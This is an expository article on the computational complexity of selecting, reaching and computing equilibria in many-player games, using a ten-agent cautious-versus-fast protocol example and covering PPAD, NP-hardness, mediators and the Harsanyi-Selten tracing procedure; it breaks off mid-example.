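# The complexity of selecting, reaching and moving between equilibria in games with many players

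## Games, stable outcomes and computational hardness

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations where each participant's result depends on what the others do. Its central idea is the Nash equilibrium, a choice of strategy for every player such that no player gains by changing only their own. Many games have several equilibria, and one may be much better for everybody than another. Economists want to know which one people will play. Computer scientists ask how much computation it takes to find an equilibrium at all, and whether players could reach one in a reasonable time.

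Suppose ten software agents share a system, and each must choose a cautious or a fast protocol. A cautious agent earns m/10, where m is the number of cautious agents, including itself. A fast agent earns 0.75 whatever the others do. It is an equilibrium for all ten to be cautious, because each earns 1 and would drop to 0.75 by switching alone. It is also an equilibrium for all ten to be fast, because each earns 0.75 and would drop to 0.1 by switching alone. In general, an agent prefers caution if at least seven others are cautious, since it then earns at least 0.8, and prefers speed if six or fewer are, since caution would then earn it at most 0.7.

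All ten agents would be better off at all-cautious, and at all-fast none of them has a reason to move alone. The example raises three questions that are easy to run together:

- **Selection:** which of the two equilibria will the agents play, or which should they play?
- **Reachability:** does some sequence of moves that the agents would make of their own accord lead from all-fast to all-cautious?
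- **Cost:** what must an outsider pay or do to bring the move about? The first agent to leave all-fast gives up 0.65 and the seventh still gives up 0.05. Only the eighth gains.

The selection problem arises in AI safety when several developers separately train agents that must then interact. *Equilibrium and prior selection problems in multipolar deployment* (Clifton, 2020) treats each developer's choice of agent as a move in a game with many equilibria. Two teams might each train a population of agents that interact well with one another, but the two populations could still do badly together because they have settled into different equilibria. Testing each population alone would not reveal this problem.

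*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) uses the word miscoordination for the failure of agents with a shared objective to align their behaviour. The researchers trained one copy of GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI language model, on American rules for making way for emergency vehicles and another on Indian rules, under which drivers pull over to the other side. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training. The rate itself means little now, because the experimenters gave the models conflicting rules and the models are old. Hammond and colleagues expect such failures to become less common as agents get better at communicating, except where agents have no time or channel to communicate.

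All-fast is a different kind of failure, since the agents coordinate perfectly on the worse outcome. This is closer to the worry that Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026) raise in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*. They argue that once other people and systems adapt to a deployed AI system, its good performance becomes "an equilibrium property of the coupled system", which its developer cannot secure by optimising that system alone. They worry less that the coupled system will fail to settle than that it will settle badly and stay there because of habits, infrastructure and network effects. Theirs is a position paper that argues mostly by analogy with markets and social conventions, so how hard it is to leave a bad equilibrium is still a question for the theory.

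### Kinds of equilibrium

A pure strategy is one definite action, and a mixed strategy is a probability distribution over actions. A best response is an action that does at least as well as any other, given what everyone else is doing. In a pure Nash equilibrium every player plays a definite action that is a best response. In a mixed one the players randomise independently, and every action that a player uses with positive probability is a best response to the others' distributions. In symbols, a profile x of mixed strategies is an equilibrium if

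uᵢ(x) ≥ uᵢ(a, x₋ᵢ) for every player i and every action a,

where uᵢ is player i's expected payoff and x₋ᵢ stands for the strategies of everyone else. Some games, such as rock-paper-scissors, have no pure equilibrium. John Nash proved in 1951 that every game with finitely many players and actions has a mixed one.

The ten-agent game has exactly one equilibrium besides the two pure ones. If every agent is cautious with probability p, the expected payoff from caution is (1 + 9p)/10. This equals 0.75 at p = 13/18, or about 0.72, where each agent is indifferent. The equilibrium is unstable, because a slight rise in any one agent's caution makes caution the better choice for all the others.

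In a correlated equilibrium, players need not randomise independently. A trusted third party draws one strategy for each player from a publicly known joint distribution and privately tells each player their own. The distribution is a correlated equilibrium if no player gains by disobeying when the others obey. Papadimitriou and Roughgarden, in *Computing Correlated Equilibria in Multi-Player Games*, illustrate it with the game of chicken. Two drivers approach a crossing. Both earn 4 if both stop and 0 if both go. If only one goes, that driver earns 5 and the other earns 1. In the mixed Nash equilibrium, each driver tosses a coin and earns 2.5 on average. With a traffic light that picks one driver at random to go, each earns 3 on average. If the light also shows red to both drivers a third of the time, each earns about 3.33 and still has no reason to run it, and their total is higher than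 in any Nash equilibrium of the game.

Correlated equilibria matter here partly because of how they arise. A player's regret after T rounds is the average payoff that the best single action would have earned against the others' actual play, minus the average payoff that the player did earn:

regret = (1/T) · [ maxₐ Σₜ uᵢ(a, s₋ᵢᵗ) − Σₜ uᵢ(sᵗ) ],

where sᵗ is the profile in round t. A no-regret learner is one whose regret tends to zero or below, whatever the others do. Simple rules achieve this. One of them, smooth fictitious play, chooses each action with a probability that grows exponentially with the action's average past payoff. Roughgarden (2018), in *Barbados Lectures on Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics*, shows that if all players follow it, then after a number of rounds proportional to (log k)/ε², with k actions per player, the average of their joint play is within ε of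 a coarse correlated equilibrium. That is a weaker notion, in which no player gains by committing to one fixed action before hearing the advice. Learners that meet a stricter test, in which hindsight may replace each action by a different one, approach correlated equilibria proper.

However, agents with low regret can still end up in a bad outcome. Ten agents that always play fast have no regret, because each earns 0.75 a round and would have earned only 0.1 by playing cautiously against the other nine. An outsider who pays such learners can use their low regret to steer them, but without payments they may stay where they are.

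### The graph of self-interested moves

The best-response graph shows the moves by which players might reach an equilibrium. It has one node for each profile of pure actions, and an arrow from one profile to another if a single player can make that move by switching to a best response and strictly gains. *Game Connectivity and Adaptive Dynamics* (Johnston, Savery and colleagues, 2023) uses this graph to classify games. Its sinks, the nodes with no outgoing arrows, are the strict pure equilibria, where any player who switched alone would be worse off.

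The graph for the ten agents has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 nodes. Every path from the 848 profiles with six or fewer cautious agents ends at all-fast, and every path from the 56 profiles with eight or more ends at all-cautious, so no path leads from one equilibrium to the other. The 120 profiles with exactly seven can lead to either equilibrium, depending on which agent moves first. A fast agent sees seven cautious others and would switch to cautious, while a cautious agent sees only six and would switch to fast.

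This graph has no cycles, because the game is a potential game. In such a game a single function of the profile changes by exactly the mover's gain whenever one player switches. Here the function is

Φ(m) = (1/10 − 0.75) + (2/10 − 0.75) + … + (m/10 − 0.75),

with Φ(0) = 0. Every self-interested move raises Φ, so play can never return to a profile that it has left. The function falls from 0 at all-fast to −2.45 with seven cautious agents and then climbs to −2 at all-cautious. Each equilibrium is a peak, and the higher peak is the outcome that is worse for everyone. Φ adds up the movers' gains and leaves out what each move does to the agents that are already cautious, each of which gains 0.1 whenever one more agent joins them.

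Many games have no potential function. Their graphs may contain cycles, and play can then end up in a sink equilibrium, a set of profiles that players can move among but cannot leave through self-interested moves.

### How to write down a large game

Computer scientists measure the difficulty of a problem by how the running time needed to solve it grows with the length of the input. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input length. The difficulty of a problem about games therefore depends heavily on how the input represents the game.

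The obvious form is a table that lists every player's payoff in every profile. With n players and k actions each there are kⁿ profiles, so the table has n · kⁿ entries. That comes to 10,240 numbers for the ten agents, and for a hundred agents with two actions it comes to more than 10³². An algorithm that inspects every profile counts as fast if the input is the table, since reading the table already takes that long. Papadimitriou and Roughgarden call such problems easy "for the wrong reason". A game that anyone cares about must have a shorter description, and they study several families of these succinct games:

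- In a **symmetric game** the players are interchangeable, and a payoff depends only on the player's own action and on how many others chose each action. Ten agents with two actions need 20 numbers.
- In an **anonymous game** payoffs still depend only on counts, but each player has their own payoff rule. Ten agents need 200 numbers.
- In a **graphical game** the players sit on a network and only their neighbours' actions affect them.
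- In a **congestion game** each player picks a set of resources, such as the roads on a route, and the delay on each resource depends on how many players use it.

Checking all 2ⁿ profiles is impractical for any of these, even though it would count as taking polynomial time if the same game were written out as a table.

### Classes of problems

**P** is the class of problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time. It includes finding an equilibrium of a two-player zero-sum game, where one player's gain is the other's loss, because this can be written as a linear program, which maximises a linear function under linear constraints.

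**NP** contains the problems whose solutions a computer can check in polynomial time, whether or not it can find them that quickly. An example is the travelling salesman problem of deciding whether there is a tour of given cities shorter than a given length. A problem is NP-hard if it is at least as hard as every problem in NP.

Theorists compare the difficulty of two problems using reductions. A reduction from problem A to problem B consists of two fast translations. One turns any instance of A into an instance of B, and the other turns any solution of that instance into a solution of the original one. A fast method for B would then give a fast method for A, so B is at least as hard as A. A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and every problem in the class reduces to it.

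Finding a Nash equilibrium is almost certainly not NP-complete, because an equilibrium always exists. *A Survey of PPAD-Completeness for Computing Nash Equilibria* (Goldberg, 2011) presents Nimrod Megiddo's argument for this. Suppose satisfiability, the problem of finding values that make a logical formula true, could be reduced to finding an equilibrium. A formula that no values satisfy would then translate into a game with an equilibrium, and anyone given that equilibrium could check that it translates back into no solution. The equilibrium would therefore give a short proof that the formula has no solution, but theorists think it very unlikely that all unsatisfiable formulas have short proofs. They therefore use separate complexity classes for problems with guaranteed solutions, sorted by why a solution must exist.

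**PPAD** contains the problems in which a solution exists because a path must end somewhere. The path lies in a network of 2ⁿ nodes, each with at most one arrow in and one arrow out. A short program gives the neighbours of any node, and one node where a path starts is known. The task is to find another end of a path. Following the path from the known node always works but may take exponentially many steps. Finding one Nash equilibrium is the standard example of a PPAD-complete problem.

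**PLS** contains the problems in which a solution exists because every sequence of improvements must end. A computer can quickly find a better neighbour of any candidate or confirm that there is none, but the sequence of improvements may be exponentially long. Finding a pure equilibrium of a congestion game is PLS-complete.

**CLS** contains continuous local search problems, such as finding a point where gradient descent stops. Gradient descent repeatedly steps in the direction in which a function falls fastest. In *The Complexity of Gradient Descent*, Fearnley, Hollender and colleagues (2020) proved that CLS equals the intersection of PPAD and PLS, though many had believed CLS was smaller. Others soon used this result to show that finding a mixed equilibrium of a congestion game is complete for this intersection.

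**PSPACE** contains every problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes, so it includes all the classes above. Predicting where a process goes can be far harder than solving the problem that the process is meant to solve. Fearnley and colleagues mention the simplex method, which solves linear programs by moving from corner to corner of the region of allowed solutions. A run of this method can encode any PSPACE computation, although linear programming is in P. Similarly, predicting which equilibrium the players' moves will reach can be far harder than finding one.

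### How a game can simulate a computation

The central hardness result comes from *The Complexity of Computing a Nash Equilibrium* (Daskalakis, Goldberg and Papadimitriou, 2009), which showed that finding an equilibrium is PPAD-complete with three players. Xi Chen and Xiaotie Deng extended this to two players within months. The reduction starts from the problem of finding an approximate fixed point of a continuous function from a cube to itself, meaning a point that the function barely moves. Three players with two actions each represent a point in the cube, and the probability with which each plays one of the actions gives a coordinate. Other players act as arithmetic gates, with payoffs chosen so that in equilibrium a gate's probability equals, say, the sum of two other players' probabilities. Together the gates compute the function at the point, and the first three players have an incentive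 to shift their probabilities toward the result. This incentive disappears only near a fixed point, so any equilibrium of the game gives an approximate fixed point. The last step converts this large graphical game into a game with three players.

The ten-agent game cannot contain such machinery because its agents are interchangeable. Checking the eleven possible values of m is enough to find the pure equilibria. More generally, Papadimitriou and Roughgarden show that symmetric games with many players and few actions can be solved in polynomial time, even for mixed equilibria.

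Equilibria can be harder to find when each agent has its own payoff rule. Liu's *The Complexity of Exact and Approximate Nash Equilibria in Anonymous Games* (2026) proves that, with only two actions, it is PPAD-complete to find a profile in which no player can gain more than 2 to the power −nᶜ, for any fixed rational c > 0. This holds even if one action always gives the same payoff, as the fast protocol does. In Liu's construction, different players randomise on widely separated scales, so the exact probabilities of particular counts reveal information about individual players, even though the counts don't identify who chose each action. The result depends on requiring such high precision. If n = 100 and c = 1, the permitted gain is about 10⁻³⁰, which no practical agent would notice. For any fixed tolerance and number of actions, polynomial-time algorithms have existed for years.

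The difficulty of finding a correlated equilibrium also depends on how the game is described. Given the full table, correlated equilibria are the solutions of a linear program with one unknown per profile. Papadimitriou and Roughgarden found a way to compute one in polynomial time for all four families of succinct games above, without writing out that program. Their method requires each player's list of actions to be of manageable length. *The Complexity of Correlated Equilibria Beyond Normal-Form Games* (Anagnostides, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2026) studies polytope games, in which a strategy is a point in a many-sided region that may have exponentially many corners, as when an action is a whole route through a network. Finding even an approximate correlated equilibrium in these games is PPAD-complete. The question is still open for games played move by move on a tree.

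| Game | Task | Complexity | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two players, zero-sum, full table | Nash equilibrium | P | Roughgarden |
| Three players, full table | Nash equilibrium | PPAD-complete | Daskalakis and colleagues |
| Symmetric, many players, few actions | Nash equilibrium | P | Papadimitriou and Roughgarden |
| Anonymous, two actions | Nash equilibrium within a fixed tolerance | P | Liu |
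| Anonymous, two actions | Nash equilibrium within an exponentially small tolerance | PPAD-complete | Liu |
| Congestion | Pure Nash equilibrium | PLS-complete | Fearnley and colleagues |
| Congestion | Mixed Nash equilibrium | CLS-complete | Fearnley and colleagues |
| Polytope | Approximate correlated equilibrium | PPAD-complete | Anagnostides and colleagues |

### What worst-case hardness means

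If PPAD-complete problems have no polynomial-time algorithm, then no method finds a Nash equilibrium quickly in every game. This limit also applies to the players themselves. If a simple learning rule always led them to an equilibrium in a polynomial number of steps, simulating them would be a polynomial-time algorithm. Daskalakis and colleagues conclude that a market is unlikely to reach an equilibrium that a laptop cannot compute.

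These hardness results are conditional, because nobody has proved that PPAD differs from P. Goldberg concedes that PPAD-completeness is weaker evidence of difficulty than NP-hardness, partly because researchers had found only a handful of PPAD-complete problems but thousands of NP-complete ones. As further evidence that PPAD is hard, Roughgarden notes that its hardness follows from strong enough cryptographic assumptions.

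A worst-case result guarantees only that difficult instances exist, not that a given game is hard or even that most are. The difficult instances may resemble the circuit-simulating games above and be unlike anything that people or software agents actually play. Johnston and colleagues again point to the simplex method, which is slow on specially built inputs but tends to be quick on typical ones. A hardness theorem is therefore a reason not to rely on a general method for a particular system of agents, but one still has to look at the game itself.

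All these results concern finding any one equilibrium, no matter which. Goldberg notes that finding one with a particular property is at least as hard, and this is the problem facing anyone who prefers the all-cautious equilibrium to the all-fast one.

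## Finding the equilibrium with the best outcome

Suppose a planner has the full payoff table of a game and wants the equilibrium with the highest total payoff. Complexity theorists turn this into a yes-or-no question by asking whether, given the table and a number k, the game has a Nash equilibrium in which the players' expected payoffs add up to at least k. Finding the best equilibrium would answer this for every k, so if the question is hard, the search is too. A planner who mainly wants to avoid one action, such as the fast protocol, would instead ask whether the game has an equilibrium in which a given player never plays that action.

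Gilboa and Zemel (1989), in *Nash and Correlated Equilibria*, proved that several questions of this kind are NP-hard. These include whether a game has an equilibrium in which every player earns at least r, whether it has only one equilibrium, and whether it has one that uses only actions from a given list. Their proof starts from the clique problem, which asks whether a network contains k nodes that all link to one another. They built a two-player game in which both players can earn r in equilibrium only by randomising evenly over the nodes of such a clique.

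With two players, the question about payoffs is also in NP. Given the actions that each player uses with positive probability, a linear program finds equilibrium probabilities or shows that none exist. Some algorithms try one guess of these actions after another. They are often fast in practice, but on some games they need exponentially many guesses.

### Turning a formula into a game

*Complexity Results about Nash Equilibria* (Conitzer and Sandholm, 2002) gives a single reduction that proves most of these results and several new ones. The reduction turns a logical formula into a two-player game that has a good equilibrium exactly when some assignment of true and false to the variables makes the formula true. The formula is a list of clauses, all of which must be true. Each clause is a list of literals (variables or their negations), at least one of which must be true.

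Both players have the same actions: one for each literal, one for each variable, one for each clause, and a fallback action f. With n variables, the payoffs are as follows:

- Two players who choose literals earn 1 each, unless one literal is the negation of the other. In that case both get −2.
- A variable's action earns 2 against a literal of any other variable, and 2 − n against a literal of its own variable. It punishes an opponent who neglects that variable.
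- A clause's action earns 2 against a literal outside the clause, and 2 − n against a literal in it. It punishes an opponent whose literals fail to satisfy that clause.
- The fallback f earns 0 against itself and 1 against anything else.
- In every other case a player gets −2.

It is always an equilibrium for both players to choose f, because each earns 0 and would get −2 by switching alone.

Now suppose that some assignment satisfies the formula, and that both players randomise evenly over the n literals that it makes true. These literals never contradict one another, so each player earns 1. A player who switches to a variable's action meets that variable with probability 1/n and earns

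(1/n)(2 − n) + ((n − 1)/n) · 2 = 1,

which is no improvement. Every clause contains at least one of the n literals, so a clause's action earns at most 1 as well. So does f, and contradicting one of the opponent's literals earns less. The players are therefore in equilibrium, and each earns 1.

There are no other equilibria. Playing f earns 1 whenever the opponent plays something else, so in equilibrium each player must average at least 1 when neither plays f. No outcome gives the two players more than 2 in total, and any outcome with a variable's or clause's action gives them less, so neither uses those actions. Nor do they mix f with literals, because f earns as much as a literal against literals and more against f. That leaves only literals. If a player plays a variable's literals with total probability below 1/n, the opponent gains by playing that variable's action, so every variable gets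 exactly 1/n. The players must also use the same literal for each variable, since they would otherwise sometimes get −2 and prefer f, so their literals form an assignment. If that assignment violates a clause, a player can earn 2 every time by switching to that clause's action, so the players are not in equilibrium.

For example, the formula (x₁ or not x₂) and (not x₁ or x₂) holds when the two variables have the same value. The corresponding game has nine actions. The table gives a player's expected payoff from each action against three strategies of the opponent, the last two of which are even mixes.

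| Own action | Opponent plays f | Opponent mixes x₁ and x₂ | Opponent mixes x₁ and not x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literal x₁ | −2 | 1 | 1 |
| Literal not x₁ | −2 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Literal x₂ | −2 | 1 | −0.5 |
| Literal not x₂ | −2 | −0.5 | 1 |
| Variable 1 | −2 | 1 | 1 |
| Variable 2 | −2 | 1 | 1 |
| Clause (x₁ or not x₂) | −2 | 1 | 0 |
| Clause (not x₁ or x₂) | −2 | 1 | 2 |
| f | 0 | 1 | 1 |

In the middle column no action earns more than 1, so both players mixing x₁ and x₂ is an equilibrium. In the last column the opponent's assignment violates the second clause, so that clause's action earns 2. The game has three equilibria: both players choose f, both mix x₁ and x₂, or both mix not x₁ and not x₂. Adding the clauses (x₁ or x₂) and (not x₁ or not x₂) would make the formula unsatisfiable, and the only equilibrium left would be both players choosing f.

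A formula with 100 variables and 400 clauses has about 10³⁰ possible assignments, but translating it into a game gives each player only 701 actions, so the table has 491,401 cells. Deciding whether this game has an equilibrium with a total payoff of 2 means deciding whether the formula is satisfiable. The same is true of deciding whether the game has an equilibrium that avoids f, or whether it has more than one equilibrium. These questions are therefore NP-hard, even though anyone can find one equilibrium immediately.

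Even finding an equilibrium worth some fixed fraction of the best is hard. In *New Complexity Results about Nash Equilibria*, a later version of their paper, Conitzer and Sandholm changed the payoffs so that each player earns n − 1 in a good equilibrium and a tiny amount ε at the fallback. A method that always came within a fixed fraction of the best would therefore have to find a good equilibrium whenever one exists, which no polynomial-time method can do unless P = NP.

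The reduction also shows that counting equilibria is #P-hard, because the game has one equilibrium for each satisfying assignment, plus the fallback. The class #P contains problems that ask how many solutions exist, where a computer can check each solution quickly. A planner who has found several equilibria may therefore have no practical way to learn how many others there are.

### Three or more players

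With three players, the expected payoff of an action involves products of the other two players' probabilities. Even if we know which actions each player uses, we still have to solve a system of polynomial equations and inequalities, which linear programming can't do. Etessami (2014), in *The complexity of computing a (perfect) equilibrium for an n-player extensive form*, points out that in some of these games every equilibrium involves irrational probabilities, so it can't be written exactly as a list of fractions.

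The complexity class that fits this problem is the existential theory of the reals (∃ℝ), which lies between NP and PSPACE. Its standard problem is to decide whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a solution in real numbers. *The Existential Theory of the Reals as a Complexity Class* (2024) credits Schaefer and Štefankovič with the first ∃ℝ-completeness result for games, which concerns deciding whether a three-player game has an equilibrium that meets given constraints on the probabilities. Researchers have since proved the same for many other properties, and most of these results hold even when every payoff is 0 or 1. *On the Computational Complexity of Decision Problems about Multi-Player Nash Equilibria* (Berthelsen and Hansen, 2020) shows that these questions are just as hard in three-player zero-sum games, except for those that become trivial, such as the question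 about total payoff, which is always zero.

Conitzer and Sandholm's game needs many actions, but the ten agents have only two each. *Bounding the Uncertainty of Graphical Games* (Greco and Scarcello, 2012) covers games with many players and few actions. In its game, some players each choose true or false for a variable in a logical formula, and helper players give them a reason not to randomise. Other players each evaluate a clause of the formula, and a tree of further players combines the results. The player at the root plays "true" for certain in some equilibrium exactly when the formula is satisfiable. It is therefore NP-hard to decide whether some equilibrium meets a single requirement on one player's action, even when every player has only two actions.

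### Approximate equilibria

Real agents may not notice very small gains, so a planner could accept an approximate equilibrium, in which no player can gain more than ε by switching alone. In a two-player game with n actions each and payoffs between 0 and 1, if one draws about (log n)/ε² actions at random from each player's equilibrium strategy and each player mixes evenly over their sample, the result is, with luck in the draw, an approximate equilibrium with nearly the same payoffs. One can therefore search all samples of this size and keep the best approximate equilibrium. Roughgarden puts the running time at n to a power proportional to (log n)/ε², which is quasi-polynomial, meaning slower than any polynomial but much faster than exponential. The search is still impractical for large games because, with 1,000 actions and ε = 0.1, a sample would contain several hundred actions.

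A much faster method probably doesn't exist. Deligkas, Fearnley and Savani (2016), in *Inapproximability Results for Approximate Nash Equilibria*, proved that finding a nearly best approximate equilibrium takes time roughly n to the power log n, for tolerances up to about 1/8, if satisfiability takes exponential time (the exponential-time hypothesis). Rubinstein (2016), in *Settling the complexity of computing approximate two-player Nash equilibria*, proved a similar bound for finding any approximate equilibrium, for some fixed tolerance and under a corresponding hypothesis about PPAD. So once small errors are acceptable, finding the best equilibrium may not be much harder than finding an arbitrary one.

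Further evidence comes from the hidden clique problem, which is to find a large clique planted in a random network. *Inapproximability of NP-Complete Variants of Nash Equilibrium* (2011) draws on a reduction from this problem to finding an approximate equilibrium with nearly the highest value. Because the networks are random, the difficulty would not be limited to a few contrived games.

Etessami and Yannakakis showed that in games with three or more players, an approximate equilibrium can be far from every exact one unless ε is so small that writing it down takes exponentially many digits. A planner who finds a good approximate equilibrium therefore can't assume a good exact one is nearby.

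### Ruling out implausible equilibria

Game theorists also use refinements, which discard equilibria that seem implausible. A refinement may leave several equilibria, whereas the tracing procedure of Harsanyi and Selten is designed to select a single one. One of the most influential refinements is the proper equilibrium, which Roger Myerson introduced in 1978. Myerson assumed that players occasionally make mistakes, but that mistakes that reduce their payoff more are much rarer. In an ε-proper profile, each player uses every action with positive probability, and if one action earns less than another, its probability is at most ε times the other's. A proper equilibrium is a limit of such profiles as ε shrinks to zero.

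Refinements usually add little to the difficulty of finding an equilibrium. Etessami showed this for several refinements in games played move by move on a tree, and *The Complexity of Proper Equilibrium in Extensive-Form and Polytope Games* (Zhang, Anagnostides and colleagues, 2026) extended the result to proper equilibria in such games. However, the same paper proved that finding a proper equilibrium of a polytope game is NP-hard, even with two players who always receive the same payoff, which makes the game a potential game.

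The proof uses the partition problem, which asks whether a list of whole numbers can be split into two groups with equal sums. The list 3, 5, 8 can, because 3 + 5 = 8. Player 1 in effect gives each number a plus or minus sign and earns roughly the resulting sum, capped at 1. Player 1 can also take an outside option that earns −½. A perfect split has sum 0, so choosing it is a slightly smaller mistake than taking the outside option, while choosing signs with a negative sum is a larger mistake than either. Player 2 has two actions, and the better one depends on which of Player 1's mistakes is more likely. If a perfect split exists, Player 1 is far more likely to choose it by mistake than the outside option, so Player 2 chooses 1 in every proper equilibrium. If no perfect split exists, Player 2 always chooses 0.

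Two Nash equilibria of this game are easy to find, one for each action of Player 2, and at least one of them is known to be proper. Identifying a proper one is NP-hard, although both give the players the same payoff. Megiddo's argument that finding a Nash equilibrium is unlikely to be NP-hard does not apply here, because it requires that solutions can be checked quickly. Zhang and colleagues proved that even checking whether a given profile is proper is NP-hard in these games.

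### Using a mediator

The planner's most promising option is to act as a mediator and aim for a correlated equilibrium. When the payoff table is written out, a linear program can find a correlated equilibrium with the highest total payoff in polynomial time. Gilboa and Zemel showed that it is also easy to decide whether a game has only one correlated equilibrium, or whether it has one that avoids given actions.

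A mediator can avoid the difficulty in Conitzer and Sandholm's game. Suppose that every clause has three literals of different variables, a case in which satisfiability is still NP-hard. The mediator recommends a random literal to one player. With probability 1/n the other player gets the same literal, and otherwise a random literal of a different variable, so the two recommendations never contradict each other. Whatever literal a player receives, the opponent's literal belongs to any given variable with probability exactly 1/n and to any given clause with probability at least 1/n. No deviation earns more than 1, so both players follow their recommendations and earn 1 each, whether or not the formula is satisfiable.

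In succinct games, that linear program is too large to write out. The polynomial-time method for finding some correlated equilibrium still works, and Jiang and Leyton-Brown (2013) made it exact in *Polynomial-time Computation of Exact Correlated Equilibrium in Compact Games*. But Papadimitriou and Roughgarden proved that finding the best one is NP-hard in congestion games, graphical games and several other families. Their graphical game encodes a logical formula. Some players each choose true or false for a variable and always earn zero. Each of the others has a clause, names one of its variables, and earns 1 if that variable's value satisfies the clause. The clause players can all earn 1 only if the formula is satisfiable. Since the variable players earn zero whatever they choose, the difficulty lies in finding a good outcome rather than in satisfying the players' incentives.

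Barman and Ligett (2015) proved in *Finding Any Nontrivial Coarse Correlated Equilibrium Is Hard* that, in succinct games, it is NP-hard even to find a coarse correlated equilibrium with a higher total payoff than the worst one. Their proof gives every player an extra action. The worst equilibrium is for everyone to play it, and a better one exists exactly when the original game has an outcome with a high enough total payoff. The result also holds for approximate equilibria and for potential games. No-regret learners quickly approach some coarse correlated equilibrium, but unless P = NP, no efficient learning rule can guarantee a better one than the worst in every such game where a better one exists.

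In games played on a tree, a mediator can make the planner's problem harder. Cheval, Horn and colleagues (2025), in *On the Complexity of the Optimal Correlated Equilibria in Extensive-Form Games*, studied a mediator who gives each player a complete plan before play begins. Deciding whether some correlated equilibrium reaches a given total payoff is then PSPACE-hard, while the same question for Nash equilibria is ∃ℝ-complete. In some of these games, the mediator must randomise over exponentially many combinations of plans to get the best result. The problem becomes NP-complete if the mediator gives advice one decision at a time.

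In polytope games, finding any correlated equilibrium is already difficult. In *Fixed Sets and the Hardness of Computing Correlated Equilibria*, Anagnostides, Golowich and colleagues (2026) used a game in which one player tries to match the other's point, while the other tries to match a function of the first player's point. A Nash equilibrium gives a fixed point of the function, but a correlated equilibrium gives only a fixed set, which is a finite set of points that are each an average of the function's values on the set. They proved that finding an approximate fixed set of limited size is as hard as finding a fixed point.

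### What the planner would need

A mediator can compute the best correlated equilibrium if the payoff table is small or the game has the right structure. Papadimitriou and Roughgarden gave polynomial-time methods for anonymous games and for graphical games whose network is close to a tree. In an anonymous game, the linear program can track how many players choose each action. For the ten agents, that means 11 counts instead of 1,024 profiles. In general, the mediator needs a fast way to find the profile with the highest total payoff after adjusting for each player's temptation to disobey. Barman and Ligett showed that solving this problem approximately is enough to find a nearly best approximate equilibrium. They found such a method for games where a player's payoff depends only on their own action and a short summary of everyone's actions.

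The planner also has to know the players' true payoffs, be able to advise each of them privately, and have their trust. In the ten-agent game, the best advice is trivial to compute. It is for everyone to be cautious, which raises the total from 7.5 to 10. But an agent gains by following this advice only if enough of the others do too, and an agent that has only seen the others play fast has little reason to expect that.

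## The Harsanyi–Selten rule for selecting one equilibrium

Whether an agent in the ten-agent game should be cautious depends on what it expects the others to do. In 1975 the economist John Harsanyi proposed the tracing procedure, which selects an equilibrium by starting from such expectations. He and Reinhard Selten made it part of a general theory of equilibrium selection in 1988. They wanted a rule that picks a single equilibrium in any game, so that players who all know the rule can work out what to expect of one another. But finding the equilibrium that the rule picks can be much harder than finding some equilibrium of the game.

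### From prior beliefs to an equilibrium

The procedure starts from a prior, which gives a probability for each action of each player and represents what the others initially expect. Everyone first chooses a best response to the prior. They then gradually give less weight to the prior and more to what the others are actually doing. At stage t, player i's payoff from action a is

(1 − t) · uᵢ(a, p₋ᵢ) + t · uᵢ(a, x₋ᵢ),

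where p₋ᵢ is the prior about the other players and x₋ᵢ is what they actually play at that stage.

At t = 0 the others' actual play makes no difference, so each player has a dominant action, one that is best whatever the others do, and the game G₀ is easy to solve. At t = 1 the players face the original game G. In between they play Gₜ = (1 − t)G₀ + tG, and the procedure follows the equilibrium as t changes. This is a homotopy method, which solves a hard problem by gradually deforming an easy one into it. Herings and Peeters (2006), in *Homotopy Methods to Compute Equilibria in Game Theory*, explain that a continuous path of equilibria always leads from G₀ to some equilibrium of G, and that for almost all games and priors there is only one such path.

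For example, suppose two agents each choose a cautious or a fast protocol. A cautious agent earns 4 if the other is also cautious and 0 otherwise, while a fast agent earns 3 either way. The game has an equilibrium where both are cautious and another where both are fast. An agent prefers caution if it expects the other to be cautious with probability above 0.75. The table shows what the tracing procedure selects from four priors.

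| Probability that agent 1 expects agent 2 to be cautious | Probability that agent 2 expects agent 1 to be cautious | Choices at t = 0 | First switch | Selected equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | Both fast | None | Both fast |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | Both cautious | None | Both cautious |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 1 cautious, 2 fast | Agent 1, at t ≈ 0.17 | Both fast |
| 0.9 | 0.72 | 1 cautious, 2 fast | Agent 2, at t ≈ 0.11 | Both cautious |

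In the third row, agent 1's payoff from caution is 3.6(1 − t), because caution is worth 0.9 · 4 = 3.6 against the prior but nothing against agent 2's actual choice, which is fast. This payoff falls to 3 at t = 1/6. Agent 2's payoff from caution is 2(1 − t) + 4t, which doesn't reach 3 until t = 1/2. Agent 1 therefore switches first, and both agents are fast from then on. In the last row, agent 2's payoff from caution is 2.88(1 − t) + 4t. This reaches 3 at t ≈ 0.11, before agent 1 has a reason to switch, so both end up cautious. The agents make the same choices at t = 0 in both rows but reach different equilibria.

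The same calculation works for the ten agents. If each expects every other agent to be cautious with probability p, the procedure selects all-cautious when p is above 13/18 and all-fast when p is below it. Starting from even odds, p is 1/2, so the procedure selects all-fast, the worse equilibrium.

The full 1988 theory guards against this by first discarding equilibria that are worse for everyone than some other equilibrium. *General Social Agents* (2025) implements the theory for small symmetric two-player games. The program starts from the set of all equilibria and uses tracing only if the earlier steps don't settle on a single symmetric one. That would give caution in both examples above. In larger games the safeguard is itself hard to compute, since it is NP-hard to tell whether a game has an equilibrium that both players prefer to one they already know.

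### The other end of the line

*The Complexity of the Homotopy Method, Equilibrium Selection, and Lemke-Howson Solutions* (Goldberg, Papadimitriou and Savani, 2011) proves that computing the equilibrium selected by the tracing procedure is PSPACE-complete, even with two players. The problem is in PSPACE because a computer can follow the procedure's path while storing only its current position. The difficult part of the proof is showing that the problem is at least as hard as every other problem in PSPACE.

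Their proof starts from the end-of-the-line problem, the one that defines PPAD: given a network of lines and one node where a line starts, find another end of a line. Suppose the network has eight nodes, with these connections:

- 000 → 101 → 011 → 110
- 010 → 111
- 001 → 100 → 001

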